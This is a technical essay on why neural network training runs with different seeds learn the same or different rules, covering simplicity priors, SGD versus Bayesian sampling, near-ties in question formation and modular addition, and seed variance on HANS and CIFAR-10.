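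How often two runs agree on every image also depends on the size of the test. If mistakes are independent, the chance of a match on 200 similar images is the square of the chance on 100. Even if two runs matched on half of all 100-image tests, they would match on MNIST's full set of 10,000 test images about once in 10^30 tries. No realistic prior could make runs agree on every answer to a long enough test with some hard items, so it is more useful to ask whether they follow the same rule.

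Mingard and colleagues did find near-unanimity on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. They trained 2,000 copies of a convolutional network, which looks for the same local patterns everywhere in an image. More than 99% of the copies found the same function, and so did more than 99% of the random samples. The average error was about 2%, so that function must get two of the 100 images wrong. In terms of the earlier calculation, it had an advantage of at least 6.6 bits over all other functions combined.

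### A prior that spreads evenly over complexity

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* tests how strong a simplicity bias has to be, again using functions of seven binary inputs. Mingard and colleagues used a network with tanh units, whose bias they could vary by changing the standard deviation of its random weights. At a standard deviation of 1, the prior looks much like that of an ordinary network. At 8, the network is in a "chaotic" regime and its bias towards simplicity is weaker.

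Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 input patterns and tested them on the other 64, so 2^64 functions fitted each training set. They ran 1,000 random initialisations for each of three target functions. The runs found many different functions, which they did not find surprising given how many fitted. With the ordinary network, the most common function was typically simpler than the target. With the chaotic network, most runs found functions more complex than the target, and it generalised much worse on simple targets.

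The explanation comes from counting. About 2^K functions have complexity K, because each extra bit of description doubles the number of possible descriptions. If each of them has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−βK), the total probability at that level of complexity is

P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−βK) = 2^((1−β)K)

When β = 1, the two factors cancel. Each level has twice as many functions as the level below, but each function is half as probable, so every level has the same total probability. The table applies the formula to an idealised set of functions with complexities from 1 to 128.

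| β | Where the probability lies | Chance that a random network has K above 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bias) | Half on the highest level | practically 100% |
| 0.9 | Half on the ten highest levels | 99% |
| 1 | The same on every level | 50% |
| 1.1 | Half on the ten lowest levels | 1% |
| 2 | Half on the lowest level | practically zero |

Mingard and colleagues found that P(K) was nearly flat for the ordinary network, as expected if β is about 1. The chaotic network was still biased towards simple functions, and they estimate that its simplest functions were 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But there are more than 10^38 functions, so each of the simplest would come up only about three times in 10^14 draws, and nearly every draw would be complex.

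Once there are training data, a flat P(K) is enough to exclude most complex functions. Mingard and colleagues tested this by discarding every run whose function exceeded a set complexity. Allowing functions more complex than the target hardly changed the ordinary network's error. They also multiplied the measured prior by an estimate of how well functions at each level of complexity fit the data, and the result closely predicted the complexities of the functions that SGD found.

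A flat prior does not concentrate nearly all the probability on one function, though. Suppose a function f fits the 64 training patterns, and consider the variants that equal f except on one of the 64 untrained patterns. Naming the exceptional pattern takes 6 bits, since 2^6 = 64. Suppose the instruction "except here" takes 2 more. With β = 1, each variant is 2^8 = 256 times less probable than f, but there are 64 variants, so together they have a quarter of f's probability. The 6 bits that name the exception make each variant 64 times less probable, and this cancels against the 64 possible exceptions, just as 2^(−K) cancels against 2^K. Variants with two or more exceptions add to the total. With β = 2, the 64 variants together would have only about a thousandth of f's probability, and nearly all runs would find f.

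This simple model matches the scatter in both experiments. Halving a function's probability for each additional bit of complexity can make one function far more probable than any single alternative without making it the usual outcome. Mingard and colleagues report that they could not make their networks' bias significantly steeper, and they point out that a much steeper bias would make complex functions hard to learn even when they are correct.

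### From single functions to rules

Most of those variants would count as the same rule, and the odds between two rules depend on the total probability of each rule's versions. Let N(j) be the number of versions of a rule that are j bits longer than its shortest version. The odds between rules A and B are then

P(A) / P(B) = 2^(βΔK) × Z_A / Z_B, where Z = Σ N(j) × 2^(−βj)

and ΔK is now the difference between the shortest versions. If the two rules allow the same kinds of exception, Z_A equals Z_B and the odds depend only on ΔK. Runs could then differ in countless details and still agree almost perfectly about the rule.

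The odds change if one rule has more versions than the other. Suppose rule A has a single version, while rule B has 2^j versions that are j bits longer than its shortest, for every j from 0 to 15. With β = 1, each of these 16 levels contributes equally, so Z_B = 16, and the runs would split evenly if rule B's shortest version were four bits longer than rule A. With β = 2, the longer versions add so little that rule B could make up a difference of only half a bit. With β = 0.5, the longer versions dominate, and rule B's shortest version could be more than 18 bits longer than rule A and still tie.

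At the measured β of about 1, counting only the shortest program for each rule can be wrong by several bits. But if two rules have similar families of variants and their shortest programs differ by 20 bits, this prior still strongly favors the rule with the shorter program.

### How far the measurements carry over

Most of this evidence comes from networks that are tiny by current standards. In the Occam's razor paper, Mingard and colleagues argue that size matters little to why networks with more weights than data generalise at all. They found that the small network's behaviour closely matched a calculation for infinitely wide ones. Weakening the simplicity bias also worsened generalisation on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs, as it had in the small network. They treat how to improve a network that already generalises as a separate question, in which width and training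 method may matter more. Choosing between two simple rules that both fit the data is closer to this second question, because the strong prior has already excluded nearly everything else.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, applied a related measurement to a small language model, Pythia 31M. They estimated that random initial weights would have about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance, or 1.2 billion bits, of landing in the region around the trained weights where the model behaves almost identically. In their experiments, networks that had overfitted, and so generalised badly, occupied smaller regions, as the simplicity account predicts. But a ten-bit advantage is enough to turn an even split between two rules into near-unanimity, and an estimate of 1.2 billion bits would have to be accurate to better than one part in 100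 million to show which rule has that advantage.

The test sets have to be small because doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of runs needed to see the same functions recur. Mingard and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with a different set of 100 images and got a similar match between SGD and random sampling, although the frequencies of individual functions changed. If mistakes remain independent, one can also estimate probabilities on a larger test set by multiplying those from smaller ones. Neither the repeated experiment nor this estimate covers inputs for which whole rules give different outputs.

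Lempel-Ziv complexity and its alternatives are also only proxies for simplicity, and they may agree without measuring the kind of simplicity that matters for a grammar rule.

The Gaussian process approximation is exact only for infinitely wide networks. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) object that conclusions based on infinite width do not directly apply to practical networks. However, only the Bayesian half of the digit experiment assumed infinite width. The million SGD runs used finite-width networks, and a bad approximation would be more likely to weaken the match between the two halves than to produce it.

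The loss function that most classifiers use requires a further approximation, which is less reliable. It underestimates probabilities, so Mingard and colleagues multiplied all the probabilities in an experiment by a constant. The constant was 3.59 for MNIST but about 115,000 for a network that classified film reviews. This constant cancels out of the odds between two functions, so it does less harm here than its size suggests.

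### Whether SGD resembles random sampling

The most active dispute is about SGD's role in generalisation. Under the "volume hypothesis", networks generalise because good solutions fill most of the weight space that fits the data, so SGD does not need to favour them. According to Pakman and colleagues, recent tests had seemed to contradict each other. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until a network fitted up to 32 training examples, and found that these networks generalised worse than those trained with SGD. A 2026 study by Yang and colleagues used methods from molecular dynamics on larger training sets and found that typical networks that fit the data often did as well as those trained with carefully tuned SGD, or better.

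Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, and estimated how many settings of the weights gave each combination of training and test accuracy. Checking every setting is impossible, so they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and becomes less likely to return to combinations it has visited often. The correction needed to make the visits even reveals how common each combination is. Some of these walks took more than three weeks. For the simplest of their three networks, the test accuracies were:

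| Images | Training examples | Typical random fit | SGD | SGD's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 27.4 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 11.7 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 56.3% | 24.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 69.4% | 7.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 75.7% | 8.4 |

SGD's advantage was much larger with 30 examples than with 600 for all three networks on both collections. Most of the drop came before 300 examples. Between 300 and 600, the advantage grew slightly in three of the six cases, and at 600 it was still between 7 and 12 points. With 10,000 examples, Mingard and colleagues found random sampling slightly more accurate than SGD. This fits the general trend, although their networks had ordinary continuous weights.

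An ambiguous training set may behave more like the small samples. Extra data make the results of SGD and random sampling more similar by ruling out functions on which they would differ. But extra ambiguous sentences never rule out the linear or the hierarchical rule, so any bias in SGD towards one of them could remain however large the training set becomes.

Some results in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* also suggest that SGD matches Bayesian sampling least closely when functions have similar probabilities. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, the prior no longer strongly favoured a few functions. SGD's average error rose to 13.4%, against 5.8% for random sampling, and the functions that both methods found accounted for only 24% of the SGD runs. Their explanation is that the size of the region belonging to each function determines the outcome only when the sizes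 differ enough to outweigh everything else that affects training. Average error also varied with the optimiser, from 1.0% to 2.6% across four variants of SGD on the same digit task, although the Bayesian posterior was the same for all four.

Even the close match in the main experiment is too imprecise to predict how runs will split. A factor of ten is small compared with a range of 30 orders of magnitude, but it corresponds to 3.3 bits. If random sampling gave two rules equal probability and SGD reached one of them ten times as often as expected, the runs would split 10 to 1.

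Scherlis and Belrose call the strict claim that training draws networks from the Bayesian posterior "likely false" for real networks. They defend a weaker version, in which the chance that training ends in a basin is proportional to the prior probability of the low-loss region inside it. The distribution within a basin need not be Bayesian. This weaker version would be enough to calculate splits if each basin leads to a single rule.

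*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) proposes a different correction. It models the late stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, where some regions are easier to enter than others. With reasonable training settings, the distribution that SGD settles into locally is a "tempered" posterior, adjusted for which regions are accessible. Tempering usually changes how much the fit to the data counts, which would not affect the odds between two rules that fit equally well, but accessibility could affect those odds, as in the two-crater example.

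## When rival rules are almost equally simple

Near-ties in simplicity could explain why runs diverge despite a simplicity prior. With β = 1, a two-bit gap between two rules splits the runs 80/20, and even doubling β only moves the split to 94/6.

Suppose a series of changes to the training data steadily shortens one rule relative to its rival. If this reply is right, the runs should agree on the rival at first, then diverge, and finally agree on the shortened rule. The share of runs that learn the shortened rule rises from 1% to 99% as the difference in length between the two rules shifts by about 13 bits, so if the whole series shifts that difference by hundreds of bits, the runs should diverge in only a small part of the series.

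More ambiguous examples of the same kind can't change the gap, but other training material can, because a network usually learns several tasks at once and can use the same machinery for more than one. For example, a network that must also copy sentences with a complicated structure needs to represent that structure. A question rule that reuses this representation adds few bits, even though none of the copied sentences shows which question rule is right.

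### Exact ties in modular addition

In modular addition, a well-studied task, some rival rules are exactly equally simple. Numbers in this task wrap round to zero when they reach a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers often set the limit at 113 and train a small network on some of the possible sums.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), by Neel Nanda and four colleagues, describes how such a network finds the answer. It places each number t on a circle at an angle of 2πkt/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding the angles for a and b gives the angle for a + b. The network then gives each candidate answer c a score of

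cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

added up over all the frequencies it uses, and the right answer scores highest. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 against 1 for the right one, so networks normally use several. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, found that similar networks could not do the task with one frequency, while three brought the loss close to zero.

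Frequencies k and 113 − k trace the same circle in opposite directions, which leaves 56 different ones. A symmetry makes all 56 equivalent. Multiplying every number by 5, for example, and wrapping the results at 113 only reorders the numbers, because 113 is prime, and every correct sum stays correct. It also turns a network with frequency k into one with frequency 5k. The random initial weights are drawn from the same distribution for every number, so the reordered network is exactly as likely to arise as the original. A particular choice of training sums may favour some frequencies slightly, but this averages out over random choices. A programmer may need a few more bits to write "37" than "1", but this doesn't affect how likely a randomly initialized network is to learn either frequency.

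Nanda and colleagues checked four more seeds with the same set-up. All four networks learned the same algorithm but used different frequencies, as expected from the symmetry. Their main network used five frequencies out of a possible 56. There are 3,819,816 ways to choose five, so two runs would rarely end with the same set, however steep the simplicity prior.

The initial weights strongly influence which frequencies survive. Ding and colleagues fixed the initial embedding, the list of numbers that stands for each input, and varied everything else over 50 runs. They repeated this for ten embeddings. The stronger a frequency was in the initial embedding, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. When they made one frequency much stronger than the rest, it survived in nearly every run.

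Ties do not always make whole networks differ, because a wide enough network has room for every option. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 hidden neurons on sums that wrap at 23, and it used all 11 available frequencies. They proved, for a simplified version of training, that the frequencies compete within each neuron and that their random initial sizes and alignments determine which one wins. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that the winners are spread evenly over the frequencies, again as symmetry predicts.

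Networks that share an algorithm can still score the candidate answers quite differently. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.446 between the scores that networks gave to all candidate answers when they differed just in their initial weights. Networks trained with different weight-update methods had correlations between 0.427 and 0.467, so changing the method made about as much difference as changing the seed.

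Researchers have disagreed about whether all these networks use one algorithm. Earlier work distinguished "clock" networks, which add the two angles, from "pizza" networks, which average two positions on the circle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both are versions of one procedure, in which neurons respond to different groups of answers and the correct answer is the one that all the groups share. The paper also covers limits that are not prime, where the symmetry is incomplete. With a limit of 66, frequency 22 puts the numbers at only three points on the circle, so no reordering turns it into frequency 1. Networks can have fewer neurons for a frequency that divides the limit.

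All these networks give the right sums, so they follow the same rule and differ only in how they compute it. They show that when options are exactly equally simple, no simplicity prior can make runs agree on one. But no reordering of words turns the linear rule for questions into the hierarchical one, so if those two rules are almost equally simple, there must be a different explanation.

### A large gap

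If near-ties in simplicity cause divergence, runs should agree when one rule is clearly simpler. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured each feature's simplicity independently of what the networks learned, by counting the straight pieces in the simplest boundary that separates two classes using that feature alone.

In one of their datasets, each example has 50 coordinates. A single cut on the first coordinate separates the classes. The classes alternate in five bands along each of the other 49, so separating them there takes four cuts. Any one of the 50 coordinates is enough to classify every example correctly.

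Shah and colleagues then shuffled the values of some coordinates between examples to see which ones the trained networks used. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex ones had no effect on the classifications. This held for three types of network and on a second dataset, where the simplest coordinate had five bands and the others seven. With the simple coordinate removed, the networks learned the complex ones well. Combinations of independently trained networks also did not use the complex coordinates, which means the individual runs had agreed.

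The preference persisted even when Shah and colleagues raised the number of complex coordinates to 249. If each offers an equally good rule, their number alone gives them an advantage of log₂ 249, or about 8 bits. For a sampler with β = 1 to return the simple rule in 99% of runs, that rule would have to be about 15 bits shorter than each complex one. Shah and colleagues did not measure the gap in bits, so their result shows that runs agree when the gap is large, but not how large it has to be.

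They also proved a theorem about a simplified version with one simple coordinate, one three-band coordinate and many noise coordinates. After a few steps of training, the weights on the simple coordinate are larger than those on the three-band coordinate by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of coordinates. The probability that this holds approaches 1 as the number of coordinates grows. That probability is partly over the random initial weights, so the theorem amounts to a proof that nearly all seeds agree.

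In one experiment, the networks agreed more than a prior over finished functions can easily explain. Shah and colleagues changed the data so that the simple coordinate gave the right class for only 95% of examples, while each seven-band coordinate was always right. The networks still used the simple coordinate and scored about 95% on new examples. They got between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples right, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions. Listing the roughly 500 exceptions in 10,000 training examples takes far more bits than describing the six-piece boundary of a seven-band coordinate, so a learner that compared whole functions by length would have switched to a seven-band coordinate. The networks seem to have learned the simple coordinate first and memorised the exceptions afterwards, which is closer to path dependence. Some of the agreement in the other experiments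 may have the same cause.

### Locating a tie in advance

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* comes closer to a direct test, because it estimates where a tie should fall before checking which feature the networks use. The task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is smaller or greater than 5. Each image also has a colour that often matches the right answer, and some versions have a watermark that is more informative but comes from a bank of random patterns that the network has to memorise.

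Suppose that a model using feature 1 takes L₁ bits to describe and then needs D₁ bits per example to encode the labels, and likewise for feature 2. The total lengths are equal when the number of training examples is

N* = (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂)

If feature 2 takes 2,000 more bits to describe but saves a tenth of a bit per example, the two features tie at 20,000 examples. With a sampler at β = 1, the share of runs using feature 2 would rise from 1% to 99% between about 19,934 and 20,066 examples, so hardly any training set would be of a size at which seeds diverge.

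To estimate L for a feature, the researchers trained networks on data in which only that feature carried information about the label. They added up the extra bits the networks needed to encode new labels before they had fully learned the feature. A feature that networks learn from a few examples therefore has a small L. The predicted switching points correlated at 0.976 with the training-set sizes at which networks actually changed their main feature. Networks switched at a smaller training-set size when the colour was less reliable and at a larger one when the bank of watermarks was larger, as the formula implies.

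This is good evidence that changing the data moves networks from one feature to the other roughly where description lengths predict. It is weaker evidence about seeds, because the near-tie reply needs some runs to use one feature and other runs the other. Around the switching point, networks instead relied partly on both features, and the change was gradual. Description length was also measured using the same kind of network whose behaviour it predicts, so "simple" here means "quick for this network to learn". That makes the prediction more likely to succeed, but we learn little from it about simplicity in general.

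### Changing the sentences in question formation

Qin and colleagues took a case in which runs split between two rules and varied the data. They kept the question-formation examples fixed and changed the sentences in the separate copying task. Some of these sentences were centre-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb ("My unicorn who doesn't sing does move"). The others were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end ("My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait").

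The first experiment used three versions of the training data, with 50 seeds each. No run learned the hierarchical rule when there was no copying task or when all the copied sentences were right-branching. Most runs learned it when all the copied sentences were centre-embedded. None of the copied sentences shows how to form a question, so they must have changed the balance between the two rules indirectly, as the near-tie reply allows.

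Qin and colleagues then combined 50,000 questions with 50,000 copied sentences in various proportions:

| Right-branching share of copied sentences | Result on the out-of-distribution questions |
|---|---|
| 0% | Strong tendency towards the hierarchical rule |
| 1% | Hierarchical rule much less likely |
| 10% | Stable runs near 0% or near 100%, other runs oscillating |
| 99% | Consistently 0%, the linear rule |
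| 100% | About 25%, neither rule |

The bottom row is at chance level, because the network chooses among four auxiliaries (do, does, don't and doesn't). So the network learns the linear rule only when the training data includes at least a few centre-embedded sentences. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the low diversity of right-branching sentences. Right-branching sentences all have much the same structure, and a network can memorise a few structures without learning a rule that extends to new ones.

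To separate stable runs from oscillating ones, they measured accuracy on the out-of-distribution questions every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the change from one measurement to the next. This average is the total variation:

TV = (1/T) × Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

where T is the number of measurements, about 150 for a run of 300,000 steps. A run that stays at 100% has a total variation of 0. One that moves once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a total variation of only 0.007, while one that alternates between 20% and 80% has 0.6. In every mixture, the less stable a run was, the closer its final score tended to be to the middle.

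The pattern in the table broadly matches the reply, with the hierarchical rule favoured at one end, the linear rule near the other and divergence in between. But the runs diverge over a wide range. Going from 1% to 10% replaces 4,500 sentences. If the runs are split at both points, the gap moved by at most about 13 bits, or less than 0.003 bits per replaced sentence. Zhao and colleagues likewise found bimodal scores over a wide range of mixtures. Yet the first 500 right-branching sentences had a large effect, even though the question examples already contain sentences of that kind, so no new grammar was required.

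A defender could say that description length depends on which structures a network has to handle and hardly at all on how many examples it sees of each. The gap between the rival rules would then stay almost constant across the middle mixtures. This would explain the wide zone, but only if the gap also happened to be within a few bits of zero throughout.

The reply also explains little about the runs that oscillate. On the original dataset, every run initially scored 0% on the out-of-distribution questions, around the time its training loss settled. Some runs later moved towards the hierarchical rule, and some of those kept oscillating even as the learning rate fell. This doesn't much resemble drawing a rule once from a posterior.

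A single network may contain both rules throughout training. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained network that scored 30% on the out-of-distribution questions and switched off some of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Depending on which heads they switched off, the remaining subnetwork scored 100% or 0%. They could find both subnetworks for most of training. When the training data included examples that only the hierarchical rule fits, they could not find the linear subnetwork with any of 128 search settings. In an oscillating run, then, perhaps neither subnetwork has gained lasting control of the output.

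Ahuja and colleagues also shifted the balance between the rules by changing what the networks learned to predict, while keeping the sentences the same. Networks that learned to predict every word, including those of the original statement, averaged about 76% over five seeds. The best setup that predicted only the output averaged 60%, with three of its five seeds scoring 100%. Predicting every word gives a network more use for a full grammar, so the hierarchical rule could add less complexity. This explanation fits the near-tie reply, but Ahuja and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis.

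### How close the grammars are

Nobody seems to have calculated the gap in simplicity between the rival rules for question formation. Ahuja and colleagues calculated it for their simpler agreement task, where one rule matches the verb to its subject and the other matches it to the nearest noun. They left out question formation because its pairs of sentences need a more complicated kind of grammar.

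They used two training sets for the agreement task. The larger had 120 sentence types, including some with relative clauses. A type is a sequence of categories, such as "determiner, singular noun, intransitive verb". The smaller had 12 types, none with relative clauses. For each set they compared several grammars, including a "one-state" grammar in which any category can follow any other. The figures are natural logarithms, so a difference of 1 is one nat, or about 1.44 bits.

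| Training set | Hierarchical grammar | Linear grammar | One-state grammar | Hierarchical lead over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 types | −1006 | −1235 | −2355 | 229 nats (330 bits) |
| 120 types, grammars shortened automatically | −984 | −1051 | −2355 | 67 nats (97 bits) |
| 12 types | −203 | −220 | −172 | 17 nats (25 bits) |

Transformers trained on the larger set followed the hierarchical rule for nearly all main verbs, as its large lead predicts. On the smaller set, the hierarchical grammar still leads the linear one by 25 bits, so nearly all seeds should learn the hierarchical rule if these were the only two candidates. But the one-state grammar leads the hierarchical one by 31 nats, or 45 bits.

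The networks trained on the smaller set got about 50% of the main verbs right by the hierarchical rule. At least some of them probably followed neither rule. Ahuja and colleagues report only averages over five seeds for this set, but if every run had consistently followed one rule or the other, each would have scored 0% or 100%. Five such scores can average 40% or 60% but not 50%. The runs that followed neither rule may have behaved like the one-state grammar, which has no agreement between nouns and verbs and so would score 50% in every run.

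The networks' preference also depended on their depth. On the smaller set, networks with two layers scored close to 0%, which means they followed the linear rule, while networks with more than four layers showed no preference. The lengths of the grammars don't change with network depth, so they cannot explain this difference.

The gap also depends heavily on choices in the calculation. The second row of the table comes from a program that merges redundant symbols in the grammars. Merging them reduced the hierarchical grammar's lead from 330 bits to 97. On the smaller set, the same program produced a grammar that no longer enforced the hierarchical rule.

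How one counts the data makes an even larger difference. Ahuja and colleagues counted each sentence type once, but the networks were trained on 50,000 sentences. Before shortening, the linear grammar fits the 120 types better by 23 nats, or about 0.19 nats per sentence. Over 50,000 sentences, that comes to about 9,600 nats, which would far exceed the hierarchical grammar's advantage of 252 nats in the prior. After shortening, the hierarchical grammar is simpler and fits better, so it beats the linear one under either count. But if one counts all 50,000 sentences, a grammar that merely lists the 120 types would beat both. These choices change the result by hundreds or thousands of bits, far more than the few bits that separate rules in a near-tie.

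Qin and colleagues provide seed-level evidence on tense inflection, a closely related task from which Ahuja and colleagues took their agreement sentences. The network puts a past-tense sentence into the present. Given "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the hierarchical rule produces "smiles" and the linear rule produces "smile". Qin and colleagues trained 50 seeds on each of several mixtures with different shares of centre-embedded sentences. When the share was 5%, most seeds scored below chance on right-branching test sentences, which suggests that they leaned towards the linear rule. As the share rose to 50%, most seeds came to follow the hierarchical rule on both kinds of sentence. Stable runs again ended near 0% or 100% on the right-branching sentences, and others oscillated.

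Relative clauses favour the hierarchical rule both in these runs and in the grammar calculation, but the calculation does not fit the divergence between runs. With a lead anywhere near 97 bits, the runs would not diverge, so either the lead is much smaller on the tense-inflection data or the runs are not sampling from this posterior. Qin and colleagues similarly object that the Bayesian account fails to explain why the hierarchical rule appears late in training and only in some runs.

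### Whether the reply is circular

If someone infers a two-bit gap from an 80/20 split and then cites that gap to explain the split, they have only restated the result in other units. No result could count against this version of the reply, because a different split would imply a different gap.

The reply helps explain the divergence when there is evidence for the difference in simplicity between the rules other than how the runs split. In modular addition, that evidence is a symmetry, which implies an even spread over the frequencies without any measurement of the runs. In the coloured-digit experiments, it is separate estimates of description length. There is no comparable evidence yet for question formation, so the claim that the linear and hierarchical rules are nearly equal in simplicity rests mainly on the fact that runs split between them.

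An experiment could change that by training several hundred seeds on each of five or six closely spaced mixtures and converting each split into a gap. If every replaced sentence moves the gap by the same amount, the gaps should lie on a straight line. Two mixtures would determine the line, and the others could then be checked against it. The existing results already look unpromising for this equal-effect assumption, since the first 1% of right-branching sentences had a much larger effect than a straight line through the later mixtures would suggest. The runs that never stabilise would also need a separate explanation.

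A defender also has to say how common near-ties should be. If gaps were spread evenly between −100 and 100 bits, only about 7% would be small enough for each rule to appear in at least 1% of runs. Published examples are a poor guide to how common near-ties are, because researchers who study divergence look for tasks on which runs disagree. The thirty subcategories of HANS are a fairer sample, since they were designed to detect shortcuts rather than to make seeds disagree. The 100 copies of BERT behaved much alike on more than twenty of them, which leaves up to nine with substantial divergence. The subcategories overlap in what they test, so this count is rough, but the share is well above 7%. Effective gaps may usually be much smaller than 100 bits, or something in training may let runs diverge even when the gap is so large that a sampler with β = 1 would almost always pick the simpler rule.

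## When small training noise decides the outcome

If small noise in training can decide which rule a run learns, runs could diverge even though training generally favors the simpler rule. But noise can also change a network's score without changing its rule, so a wide range of scores does not by itself show that runs learned different rules.

A *threshold shift* can occur when many test items lie close to the point where the network's answer changes. A slight rise or fall in its scores flips many answers at once, although the network still works in the same way. A *basin choice* occurs when a run passes close to the border between two basins and a small disturbance determines which one it enters. Threshold shifts mostly don't bear on the argument against a sharp prior, but basin choices do because runs can end up with different rules.

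### Many answers near one threshold

An item's margin is the network's score for the right answer minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong answer. The network gets the item right if the margin is above zero. Suppose the margins on a set of unfamiliar items follow a bell curve with mean −0.2 and standard deviation 0.5, and each run shifts all of them by the same amount.

| Shift in this run | Mean margin | Accuracy |
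|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.7 | 8% |
| −0.25 | −0.45 | 18% |
| 0 | −0.2 | 34% |
| +0.25 | 0.05 | 54% |
| +0.5 | 0.3 | 73% |

Scores of 8% and 73% could come from a much smaller difference in the probability each run gives the right answer, rather than from two different rules. If there are two possible answers and the margins are differences in log-probability, the lower-scoring run gives the right answer a probability of 33% on a typical item, and the higher-scoring run gives it 57%. A similar shift could produce much of the range that McCoy and colleagues found on sentences with swapped subjects and objects, where 100 copies of BERT scored between 0% and 66%.

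The same shift can leave the score on familiar data almost unchanged. Suppose a run becomes less likely to answer that one sentence implies another, so it does better on pairs where the right answer is "no" and worse on pairs where it is "yes". If an ordinary test set has equal numbers of both, and the margins have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, a shift of 0.5 only lowers accuracy from 84.1% to 83.4%. The hard HANS subcategories contain only pairs whose right answer is "no", so nothing offsets the shift's effect there.

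This explanation predicts that runs that do better where a shortcut fails will do worse where it works. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) analysed the 100 copies of BERT and found this pattern for every HANS shortcut. A copy that had replaced the shortcut with correct grammar would have done well both on sentence pairs where the shortcut works and on pairs where it fails.

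Even two clear clusters of accuracy can come from a single rule. Suppose the margins have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 across items, while the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5 across runs. About 37% of runs then score below 5% and 37% score above 95%, although the shifts form one bell curve. Researchers often generate test sentences from a few templates, which may give the items very similar margins.

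### Independent mistakes and shared ones

Part of any difference between two runs' scores is luck on particular test items. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, separated this luck from mistakes that items share. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run gets item i right and 0 otherwise. For N items, the variance of accuracy across runs is

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

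where the covariance sum covers each pair of items once. The variance sum measures the effect of items that go right or wrong independently, and it shrinks as the test set grows. The covariance sum measures the effect of items that go right or wrong together, and a larger test set of the same kind does not reduce it.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with ten seeds and calculated both parts. The table gives the square root of each part in percentage points, so the values need to be squared before they are added.

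| Test set | Total standard deviation | Independent part | Covariance part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Numerical reasoning test | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |

Independent mistakes account for about 56% of the variance on MNLI but less than 1% on HANS. Zhou and colleagues plotted the correlations between HANS items and found clear blocks of items from the same template. They attribute the instability to the lack of variety among HANS items and the networks' limited ability to handle the grammar.

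A shared threshold can't explain every link between items. The most strongly linked pair in HANS had opposite correct answers. "Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited" implies that the author encouraged the lawyer, but "The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager" does not imply that the senators supported the manager. The pair's covariance was 0.278, the highest possible with ten runs, so the network must have got both items right in five runs and both wrong in the other five. A general bias against answering "yes" would have made one right and the other wrong. Something more specific about how the network processes subordinate clauses must have differed between the runs.

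Zhou and colleagues also used 80% of HANS to choose the best checkpoint, or saved version, from each run, and tested it on the other 20%. Mean accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation between seeds barely fell, from 1.57 to 1.51 points. On the numerical test, accuracy could change dramatically between consecutive checkpoints. A run seems unlikely to cross into another basin and back that quickly, so threshold shifts are the more natural explanation.

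On ordinary test sets, independent luck on each example can explain nearly all the variation in accuracy between runs. In *Calibrated Chaos*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 for 64 epochs, or passes through the data. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points in test accuracy. But when Jordan split the test images in half, the top quarter of runs on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other, so nearly all of their advantage was luck.

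*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2024), a revised version of that paper, estimates how much runs would differ on an unlimited supply of similar images. It subtracts the variance that would exist if mistakes on different images were independent, which leaves the average covariance between images. This reduced the standard deviation from 0.149 points to 0.033. Mistakes on different images were almost independent, as they were in the experiment with handwritten digits. For example, 36.2% of runs got one image right and 60.7% got another right. If the two were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did.

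Jordan also proved that some variation is unavoidable if the runs are calibrated as a group. Calibration means, for example, that of all the images that 30% of runs call a cat, about 30% are cats. For a task with two classes, the variance from a test set of n items is then about

error rate / (2n)

when the runs barely differ in true accuracy. With a 2% error rate and 10,000 items, the standard deviation is 0.1 points. Across 511 two-class tasks, the formula predicted the observed spread almost perfectly.

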